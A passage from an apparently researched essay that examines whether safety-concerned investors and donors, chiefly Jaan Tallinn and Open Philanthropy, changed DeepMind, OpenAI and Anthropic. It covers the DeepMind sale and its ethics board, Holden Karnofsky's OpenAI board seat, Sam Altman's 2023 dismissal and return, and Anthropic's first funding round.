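Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind as large companies began competing for AI researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, auctioned his services and those of two of his students. DeepMind soon dropped out of the bidding, and Google won at $44 million. Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis concluded he had no choice but to sell.

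Accounts differ on whether DeepMind was short of money. Hodson wrote that it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. *Book review* describes growing money problems and says Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising. If *Book review* is right, Thiel probably affected DeepMind's future more by declining to invest again than by anything he asked for as a shareholder.

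Musk boasted about his investment in DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive at the time, which may have prompted Google to buy the company. Musk did not want Google to own DeepMind, and in early 2014 he tried to buy it himself, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity, but the founders turned him down. Fortune (2023) quoted his later explanation that the sale left Google with perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and practically unlimited money and computing power, under a man who "did not care about safety".

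Google offered $650 million, according to Metz and colleagues, though Hodson puts the price at $600 million. Facebook offered the founders more. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had two conditions for any buyer:

- Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.
- An independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not agree to them, and DeepMind sold to Google. Suleyman had pressed hardest for the board.

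Three years later, in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Tallinn said that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. He added that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations".

This caveat is surprising, because Tallinn was a director throughout 2013, when Hassabis spent much of his time negotiating the biggest deal in the company's history. Perhaps he only meant that he had not taken part in the talks. But if he did not know the details of the deal, he is unlikely to have written its safety terms. He could have influenced them only earlier or indirectly, by persuading the founders that such terms were worth having.

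Tallinn's explanation of the founders' choice is plausible but incomplete. Mallaby's book, as *Book review* summarises it, gives more weight to computing power, which Google could credibly promise and Musk perhaps could not. Hassabis had also talked to Zuckerberg and concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. These reasons are compatible with Tallinn's, since he said only that the ethics board was part of the decision. The founders also seem to have been serious about the board, because they gave up a larger payout from a buyer who refused it.

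But the demand came from the founders. None of these accounts traces either condition to Thiel, Nosek or Tallinn. Musk was the only investor with a separate plan for DeepMind, which was to own it.

The sale also ended the investors' formal power. Whoever buys a whole company gets all the shareholders' votes, including the votes that appoint directors. Small investors can rarely refuse to sell, because investment contracts commonly let the majority force everyone else to join a sale. All six of DeepMind's directors resigned on 24 January 2014, two days before the date The Guardian gives for the acquisition. Google replaced them with a lawyer at its Californian headquarters, a company director in Dublin and a London solicitor.

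The founders lost their seats too, but they still ran the lab, and Google needed them to stay. The early investors received about fifty times what they had invested, according to Hodson, and kept any friendships they had made. Influence can outlast a sale if the buyer makes a binding promise before the shareholders sell, and DeepMind's founders thought they had obtained such a promise.

### The ethics board's only meeting

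A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that DeepMind and Google had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers drafted the contract, which gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. The source considered this solid legal protection. Another source said that all three founders sat on the panel.

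On paper this was far more than any investor had secured. But the contract covered a technology that did not exist yet, so the board had little to control until someone decided that DeepMind had built AGI. The contract might also have been awkward to enforce. If DeepMind itself held the rights, it would have had to assert them against Google while its own directors were Google appointees.

The board first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues report that those present included Google's co-founders, Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The attendees they name from outside Google are Musk, the investor Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk.

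The founders said they were pressing ahead but knew their technology carried serious risks. Suleyman gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", mostly about AI's effects on society. He predicted an explosion of disinformation and said people who lost their jobs would blame Google unless it shared its wealth with them. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. The meeting did not settle this disagreement, and the board never met again.

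Four months later, Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, a new lab that Musk wanted as a counterweight to Google. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis was furious because he had invited them in good faith and thought they had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to double-cross him.

The new lab also undermined Hassabis's own idea of how to make AI safe. He had hoped to gather the best researchers in one team. As Tallinn described the rest of the plan to Hsu, DeepMind would build a comfortable lead, then at some point stop and use that lead to make the situation safer. This requires a long lead, because a lab that is only three months ahead can't spend two years on safety and still be first. Tallinn said that the plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas move between the companies and keep them close together. Musk therefore probably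 affected DeepMind most after he had lost his shares, by helping to create a competitor.

In January 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would publish anything about the ethics board. He said DeepMind had convened the board and it was "progressing very well". It was mostly educating its members for now, he said, and there had been nothing major to announce. A year later, The Guardian asked again who was on the board and whether it had met. The company declined to give details, though a spokesperson said that briefing outside experts took a long time. Bostrom defended the slow pace, arguing that a body concerned with the distant future should be set up well, even if that took time.

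In 2017, outsiders could not tell whether DeepMind's board was careful or inactive. Judging by his remarks, Tallinn did not know either. He spoke warmly of the promise and called such boards a partial solution three years after he had left the company, when the board had met once.

DeepMind's health division had a more open arrangement. Suleyman set up an independent panel to oversee its work with British hospitals, and the panel's unpaid members were free to speak in public. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. According to Hodson, Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, argued that the freedom to speak made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected. In November 2018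 Google announced that it was absorbing the health division into its own, a decision the panel could criticise but had no power to stop. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

### The failed bid for independence

The founders grew more worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and in 2017 they tried to break away. Metz and colleagues report that Google responded by giving the founders and their staff higher salaries and more shares, and they stayed. Mallaby's book describes considerable tension around that time between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive. *Book review* reports that Pichai came across as somewhat short-sighted about AI. Page and Brin understood its prospects better but were no longer active enough in the company to compensate for his short-sightedness.

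The founders had some bargaining power, even though Google owned all of DeepMind. Many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and might have followed him to a competitor. DeepMind also brought Google excellent publicity, especially in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hodson thought these advantages gave Hassabis considerable power over Google.

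However, Google could afford to pay people to stay. Hassabis's shares from the sale were probably worth around £100 million, and a source told Hodson that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had delayed the date when the founders could leave with their full payout by two years. DeepMind was also losing money, £282 million in 2017 alone, so it would have needed someone else to cover losses on that scale if it left. The talks ended in 2021 with DeepMind still part of Google. Tallinn believes that Hassabis now spends much of his effort navigating Google's internal politics.

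DeepMind's founders ran the lab, employed the researchers and had a contract written by senior barristers, but they still could not get the independence they wanted. Tallinn also failed to get it for them, but as a former investor with none of these advantages, he had little chance.

### Did the founders listen to Tallinn?

Mallaby thinks investors worried about safety did not change DeepMind. He said the founders did not really want to listen to Tallinn and did not, and that Tallinn failed to influence what happened. The Estonian broadcaster ERR reported his opinion in *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, its summary of a September 2026 Wall Street Journal profile of Tallinn.

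Mallaby began pitching the book to Hassabis in November 2022, got a great deal of access, and talked with him for two hours at a time. That makes him well placed to judge, but he is a better guide to what the founders remember than to where their ideas came from. People who take good advice often come to think of it as their own, and founders have more reason than most to do so.

Tallinn's own assessment is nearly as bleak. In 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed", meaning his whole strategy of investing in AI companies to make them safer. He complained that people at the labs avoided doing anything publicly about the concerns they held in private.

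Safety concerns did shape DeepMind, but they predated Tallinn's involvement. Mallaby told Ferriss that a talk Legg gave in 2009 led to the company's founding. In the recording, Legg explains why he expects superintelligence by about 2030, then warns that it could threaten humanity and act beyond human control. When someone in the audience points out that he has offered no remedy, Legg repeats the question and giggles, which Mallaby attributes to the absurdity of contemplating one's own annihilation. Writing two days later, Wood treated the last slide, a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, as the talk's climax.

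Legg gave this talk more than two years before Tallinn joined the board, so he did not need Tallinn to tell him that AI could be dangerous. Hassabis knew enough about the danger to frighten Musk. So when Mallaby says that the founders did not listen, he can hardly mean that they ignored the danger.

DeepMind's founders more likely disagreed with Tallinn about what to do. Suleyman told the New York Times that the goal was to reduce the technologies' downsides, not to eliminate or pause them. Tallinn was disappointed in 2023 that labs he had funded did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. Someone can accept every argument about the risk and still think the best response is to build AI first and carefully. DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. An investor who keeps explaining the risks to them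 may only strengthen their belief that they should be the ones to build AI.

When founders already agree with an investor about the danger, it is also hard to measure what the investor achieved. For example, two labs might each set up an ethics board after taking money from someone like Tallinn. The first lab's founders are already worried, and he raises the chance of a board from 90% to 95%. The second lab's founders are indifferent, and he raises it from 10% to 40%. Assuming he never prevents a board that would otherwise have been created, the chance that the first lab owes its board to him is (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.95, or about 5%. For the second lab it is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40, or 75%.

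An outsider who sees a worried investor and a new ethics board can't tell whether the investor changed the lab without knowing what the founders would have done anyway. DeepMind looks much more like a lab whose founders already cared about safety than one whose investor persuaded them to. There is reason to expect the same of most labs that welcome such an investor. Founders who think the danger is nonsense have little reason to put him on their board, and he has little reason to back them. He is therefore most likely to get access to labs whose founders already agree with him, where he makes the least difference.

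Founders' public statements are not enough to show whether investors changed DeepMind. Tallinn told Hsu that a lab's leader may talk about the risk of extinction because he believes in it, or because talented employees believe in it and won't respect a leader who is dismissive. He thinks many leaders are sincere, and was encouraged that Hassabis called for some kind of slowdown in January 2026. Better evidence would be a decision that Tallinn wanted and that the founders made after first resisting it. The choice of Google was not such a decision, because by Tallinn's own account the founders already wanted an ethics board.

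According to ERR, DeepMind's success raised Tallinn's standing even though he had failed to steer the company, and his investment firm went on to buy stakes in many more technology companies. When Amodei and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, Tallinn could approach them as an early backer of one of the world's leading labs.

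## What did Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat achieve at OpenAI?

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined the lab's board for about four years. Both he and Moskovitz have publicly defended the grant, but neither named a decision that Karnofsky changed. Helen Toner joined the board after he left, and in November 2023 she helped dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

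### A lab to compete with Google

In May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. He wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If so, he said in the email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

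A month later Altman sent Musk a plan, which became evidence when Musk sued OpenAI. According to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman wanted seven to ten people to start work on the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right choice was not obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to everything. Moskovitz never became one of OpenAI's governors, but Altman had considered him for the role almost two years before Open Philanthropy made its grant.

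Musk still resented DeepMind's sale. He suggested calling the new lab "Freemind", in contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's wish for one ring to rule them all. He also told Altman that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In October 2015 Altman suggested that the two of them start a "Safety Board", which would act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous.

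The founders incorporated OpenAI as a nonprofit that December, so it depended on donors. Musk gave $38 million in the early years, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman had suggested that Musk start by committing $100 million, and the gap left room for other donors.

### The terms of the grant

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a much broader proposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March that it would recommend $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. At the time, most of that work was making AI more capable. Karnofsky would also join the board and, with another director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

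Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for serious analysis of the policy problems advanced AI might cause and for more research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He also wanted the lab to concentrate on good basic research. Open Philanthropy thought it could introduce OpenAI's staff to people in the AI safety community, such as those at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

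Open Philanthropy said its case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what OpenAI would do with the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation outside universities and government that was trying to build transformative AI, employed some of the best researchers and was advancing the field. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such organisations could offer safety researchers good jobs, make their work respectable and influence policy if powerful AI seemed near.

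Three months later, an audience member at an event asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI might make things worse. In the transcript published by GiveWell (2017), he called the grant "a big risky swing". He said philanthropists knew how to build up an academic field, but the best jobs and most of the prestige in AI were in industry, where Open Philanthropy had no idea how to make a difference. It could make a grant to OpenAI but not to Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs. Karnofsky wanted OpenAI's shape to be "partly determined by our input".

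He compared his general approach to venture capital. A donor might make ten grants, accept that nine will achieve nothing, and hope that the tenth does enough good to make up for them. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also considered plans unreliable beyond ten years, so it preferred to be in a position to react to events rather than bet on one line of research.

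This forecast about OpenAI's importance was right. By May 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion. But choosing an important company does not by itself give a donor control over it.

Open Philanthropy had once disagreed with OpenAI about openness. The lab's founders had emphasised spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI's public statements had moved closer to this view. Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected that new ones might arise.

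### Housemates and advisers

The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that they lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties mattered in practice as well as in appearance. Open Philanthropy said it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable organisations largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky would also be overseeing his housemates' safety work. Someone who knew none of the three men would have found it easier to tell the board that the work was poor, or that OpenAI gave it too little support to deserve the lab's reputation.

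On the other hand, most people who followed AI in 2017 would have named the same two labs. Karnofsky said he had also discussed the grant's advantages and drawbacks at length with MIRI, Bostrom's institute and others who worried most about OpenAI. His friendships probably helped too, because he lived with two of the company's researchers and did not have to rely on the chief executive to learn what was going on.

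### Karnofsky's time on the board

Within months of Karnofsky's arrival, OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to remain a nonprofit. They wanted far more computing power than donations seemed likely to buy. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought the data centre they needed might alone cost $100 million. In August 2017 the founders were working out the details of a funding round of $200 million to $1 billion, according to The Verge (2024). Musk was willing to support a for-profit company but wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever refused to let any one person control AGI, and the talks collapsed in September.

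Shivon Zilis, then Musk's link to OpenAI and later a member of its board, told Musk what Altman had said to her about Karnofsky. In a message quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, she wrote that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, without firmly committing to it. The figure Altman had mentioned was $100 million.

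This is the best evidence that Karnofsky used his position to press for something specific, though it is third-hand. It also suggests why he failed. According to OpenAI's later commentary, Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company but would have continued with the nonprofit if it could raise enough money. Even $100 million, more than three times the original grant, might have paid for only one data centre. Musk left the board in February 2018, and that December he told the others to raise billions of dollars a year immediately or forget it.

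In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and pay them a capped return. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, so the directors could still put the mission ahead of profit. Karnofsky may have argued for this structure, but it is weak evidence of his influence. Brockman and Sutskever had their own reasons for not wanting an investor in charge, as their quarrel with Musk had shown.

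OpenAI did a good deal of safety research during these years. At the June 2017 event, Karnofsky described a new paper whose main authors were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. They had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone writing a rule to score its attempts. Instead, a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and the program learned from these choices what to aim for. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. Christiano, who helped develop it, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021.

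The backflip paper came out too soon after the grant for Karnofsky's arrival to have caused it. Amodei and Christiano were already at OpenAI when he joined the board, and they already thought alignment was important. He could still have helped them get staff and computing power, but nobody has published the board discussions that would show whether he did.

Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, gave a similar account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Asked what Karnofsky had achieved, he answered that it is generally "pretty tough in board dynamics" to prove that one member made a difference, and that he was unsure what he could legally share. In broad terms, he wrote, Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz is not a neutral witness, but he had no obvious reason to understate the results of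 his own grant.

Moskovitz's account of how Karnofsky got the board seat also helps explain the modest result. He remembered Altman inviting Open Philanthropy to join in, not selling a seat to get the money, and said Altman would not have minded much if it had refused. Moskovitz pointed out that young companies normally give board seats to large backers and want to be on good terms with them. If he is right, Altman had little reason to think that Karnofsky would get in his way.

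Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought OpenAI had done several good things and set important precedents, and that it was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He said much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in the lab's early decisions, which he considered important. He accepted that philanthropy sometimes has unintended effects.

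Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years. It intended to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far its leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks. Neither Karnofsky in his interview nor Moskovitz in his reply gave a concrete answer to the first question. OpenAI's success shows that it remained a leading lab. Events after Karnofsky left are relevant to the third question.

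### Who inherited the seat?

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, and Dario Amodei founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. His marriage had earlier brought him closer to OpenAI, but it now made it hard for him to stay because he would have been overseeing a competitor of his wife's company.

Helen Toner joined the board that year. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before moving to a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy had helped start. Some observers guessed that Karnofsky had recommended her, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The published terms of the grant included a seat for Karnofsky, with no mention of a successor. An investor's contract may let the investor name a replacement when a director leaves, but a nonprofit's directors usually choose new members themselves.

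Toner's duty was to OpenAI's mission, and she could vote however she liked, so calling her Open Philanthropy's representative is misleading. But she came from the AI safety community and shared many of the concerns that had led Karnofsky to want the seat.

Her vote became more important as other directors left. The table shows the board just before Karnofsky left, at the time of the crisis and immediately afterwards.

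| | Mid-2021 | November 2023 | After Altman's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | None |
| Outsiders | Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd, Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Zilis | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Bret Taylor |
| Votes needed for a majority | 5 of 9 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |

Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis all left the board during 2023. Four votes to remove Altman would have been one short of a majority on the earlier board, but they were enough on the smaller one. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The seat's vote became decisive partly because three other directors happened to leave, which Open Philanthropy could not have planned for in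 2017.

### The case against Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that it had dismissed Altman, and it also removed Brockman as a director. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had voted for the dismissal. Toner gave some of their reasons on a podcast the following spring, saying that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright to the board (Fortune, 2024). Much more came out in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where she and others testified.

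In recorded testimony, Toner said that the process began when Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told her about his own worries. She said the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that no single incident was decisive (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

One of Toner's examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she learned about from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little about what the company did. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Zilis, who was a director at the time, confirmed the lack of notice and testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about it. Her testimony is some evidence for Toner's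 account, because she had no part in Altman's dismissal and sent him a kind message after it. But she is also close to Musk, who was suing Altman.

The ChatGPT launch showed a weakness of using a board seat to influence a lab. Directors have a right to information, but they mostly depend on the chief executive to know what to ask about. Karnofsky had friends on the research staff and had planned weekly visits, but Toner lived in Washington for at least part of her time on the board. Sutskever said he had not often dealt with her or McCauley before discussing Altman with them.

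Sutskever supplied much of the evidence against Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the outside directors, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to them, in a form that would disappear, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

Part of the memo concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an OpenAI panel that reviewed models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what the company lawyer Jason Kwon thought of the panel's role. But Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. Most or all of the memo's screenshots also came from Murati. He testified that he had learned "the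 critical importance of firsthand knowledge" from the affair, and said the process was rushed because the directors lacked experience.

Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another, which fits the memo. But she wanted him back after his dismissal. Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

The trial did not settle who was right. On 18 May 2026 the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. She said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. His claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so even a verdict on their merits would not have directly addressed Altman's dismissal.

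### Why the dismissal did not last

As a majority of the board, the four directors could lawfully dismiss Altman. No shareholders could vote them out, and the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary that outside investors had funded. Microsoft, one of those investors, had put in $13 billion without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board.

But the directors could not make anyone keep working for OpenAI. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Threats to resign are often empty because anyone who quits has to find another job and may be the only one to leave. Microsoft removed both problems by offering to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, so the staff could keep their colleagues and do much the same work.

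Microsoft had a strong position whether or not people left, because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. Zilis recalled that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the time that his company was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Other investors could refuse to put in more money, and employees who owned a share of future profits stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed. DeepMind's founders had also had loyal staff, but no outside company had been waiting to employ them all.

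At a meeting during the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner disagreed. Her answer makes sense for a director of a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, though it sounds extreme for a director of a company. If a charity's work has become harmful, its directors may have a duty to stop it, however much money its staff and investors lose.

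Toner's argument is much weaker because closing OpenAI would not have stopped its research. Many of the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have interfered. So even a director who thought Altman was dangerous had a reason to take him back if she could get some conditions in return.

The directors also considered merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both companies. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend but did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as the director who supported it most. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. The proposal was awkward for people who suspected that the safety community was trying to take over OpenAI, since Toner had once worked for Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president.

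That suspicion already had some basis inside the company. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he once told Altman that he supported removing her. Researchers are free to say which lab is more careful, but a director who does so in public gives her colleagues reason to question her loyalty.

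The board's mistakes probably mattered as well. Murati testified that it had not followed a process people could trust or been open about its reasons. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors might have kept more support if they had collected first-hand evidence, explained it to senior staff and talked to Microsoft beforehand. But they had a reason for secrecy, because Altman could have organised his defenders if he had known. It is hard to see how the directors could have prepared the staff without also warning him.

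Within days, Sutskever signed the letter asking for Altman's return. He testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman came back as chief executive, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired a law firm to investigate the dismissal. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm never told the public what had really happened. Murati said that Altman's management problems continued after his return.

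About six and a half years after the grant, OpenAI's board no longer included Karnofsky or Toner. The AI safety community has since regained a board seat. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that still controls the company, has appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. He is only an observer on the company's own board. Christiano was doing alignment research at OpenAI before Open Philanthropy gave it any money, and has since worked on testing AI models for the US government, so he did not need the grant to earn the appointment.

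### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

The grant could have done harm even if Karnofsky was a good director. Open Philanthropy gave general support to a lab that was mostly trying to make AI more powerful. If the money brought advanced AI closer, it left less time to make such systems safe.

Moskovitz rejected this criticism on the forum. After rereading some of the messages from 2016 and discussing them with Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". This is easy to accept, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. He thought that without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner, and so created its for-profit company and raised money from investors before 2019. Alternatively, its original donors might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy had slowed OpenAI down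 by taking part.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was large for OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was living on donations. It was almost four-fifths as large as everything Musk gave. OpenAI's founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion between them, but OpenAI could spend only what they actually sent. The grant looks small only beside later funding, such as the $13 billion that Microsoft eventually invested, which was more than 400 times as much.

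Another participant in the forum discussion compared this kind of research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. A lab with $100 million has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of at least one breakthrough. With another $30 million, its chance rises to 73%. A lab that already has $1 billion is almost certain to succeed, so the extra money makes practically no difference. The example exaggerates the effect, because a promising lab can usually raise another $30 million on the basis of smaller results, but it does show why the grant's effect on speed depends on how much money OpenAI could have raised without it.

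This defence weakens the case for the board seat. The more easily OpenAI could have replaced the money, the less the grant sped up AI, but the less reason Altman had to give Karnofsky anything in return. Karnofsky could have gained influence without the grant speeding up AI only if he persuaded people by argument, without relying on their need for money. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to work this way, but this kind of influence is the hardest to prove.

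Karnofsky had a different answer to the worry about speed. In 2017 he thought it misleading to picture a race between research that makes AI powerful and research that makes it safe, because safety research would become easier as powerful systems came closer. He doubted the value of spending ten years on safety research before making any progress in capabilities, and thought early work was useful mainly because it built a community of people used to thinking about the problem. On this view, a year's delay was worth less than good relations with a leading lab. Someone who thinks the hardest safety problems will take decades, whatever systems are available to study, should reach the opposite conclusion. Karnofsky later told Patel that faster progress was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare, but he still did not think speed was the only consideration.

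The money may also have mattered less than the people who went to work at OpenAI. Critics have argued that the grant let OpenAI and its funder vouch for each other, and one forum commenter who defended it thought its main possible harm was to encourage people worried about AI to work there. The commenter guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but that most of them would have joined OpenAI without the grant. The estimate is very rough but understandable, because Amodei, who had arrived before Karnofsky, led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that put OpenAI ahead of its competitors, before he left to start a competitor himself.

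## Does investing in Anthropic replace careless money or speed up the race?

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, hoping to displace investors who cared only about returns. For about two years the company's backers were unusually sympathetic, but by funding Anthropic they also helped start another leading lab. How much their money sped up AI depends on whether someone else would have supplied it, and the evidence on that is mixed.

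### The round of May 2021

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Tallinn had known Dario since their telephone argument in 2011, and the two met regularly while Dario was at OpenAI. Tallinn offered to pay for safety research there but gave nothing, according to Semafor. When Tallinn heard that Dario was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately. But CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* says the founders approached Tallinn, before almost anyone else. An investor whom founders seek out can usually ask for more, so the difference matters a little.

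Anthropic (2021) announced in May that it had raised $124 million, with Tallinn as lead investor. Other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The company planned to build large AI systems that people could steer and understand, and Amodei expected to concentrate on research for the time being. An investor could not fund only the safety research, because the founders wanted to study large models and had to build them first.

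The round included at least one investor who was relaxed about AI. At the only meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, Schmidt had thought the worries were completely overblown.

Tallinn described his usual pitch to founders in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 podcast interview. He tells them that he invests his own money and has no boss, whereas venture capitalists answer to the people whose money they manage. He won't push founders to take a defence contract they feel uneasy about, and he can give up a profit if that does some good. By then he had invested in about 180 start-ups, around half a dozen of which did fundamental AI research. He had bought into those for influence, but he worried about speeding them up, so he tried to own "just enough to have a voice".

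People familiar with the Anthropic deal told CNBC that Tallinn did not expect it to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. His shares were nonetheless worth $15.6 billion at the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing.

Tallinn has since written that the founders could certainly have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. As he understood it, they did not want venture capitalists' need for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. This explains why they chose him, but it also suggests that he could demand little, because they wanted an investor who would leave them alone, and agreeing to that meant giving up much of his influence in advance.

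He had doubts about the investment at the time. He discussed it with Yudkowsky and with Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, and worried that people would take it as approval. He told Semafor that a safety-focused lab was great, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor could make everyone go faster.

### A seat for Luke Muehlhauser

Tallinn did not want to sit on Anthropic's board himself because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Two years later, the institute publicly asked every leading lab to stop training more powerful models, a request that would have conflicted with his duty of loyalty to Anthropic if he had been a director.

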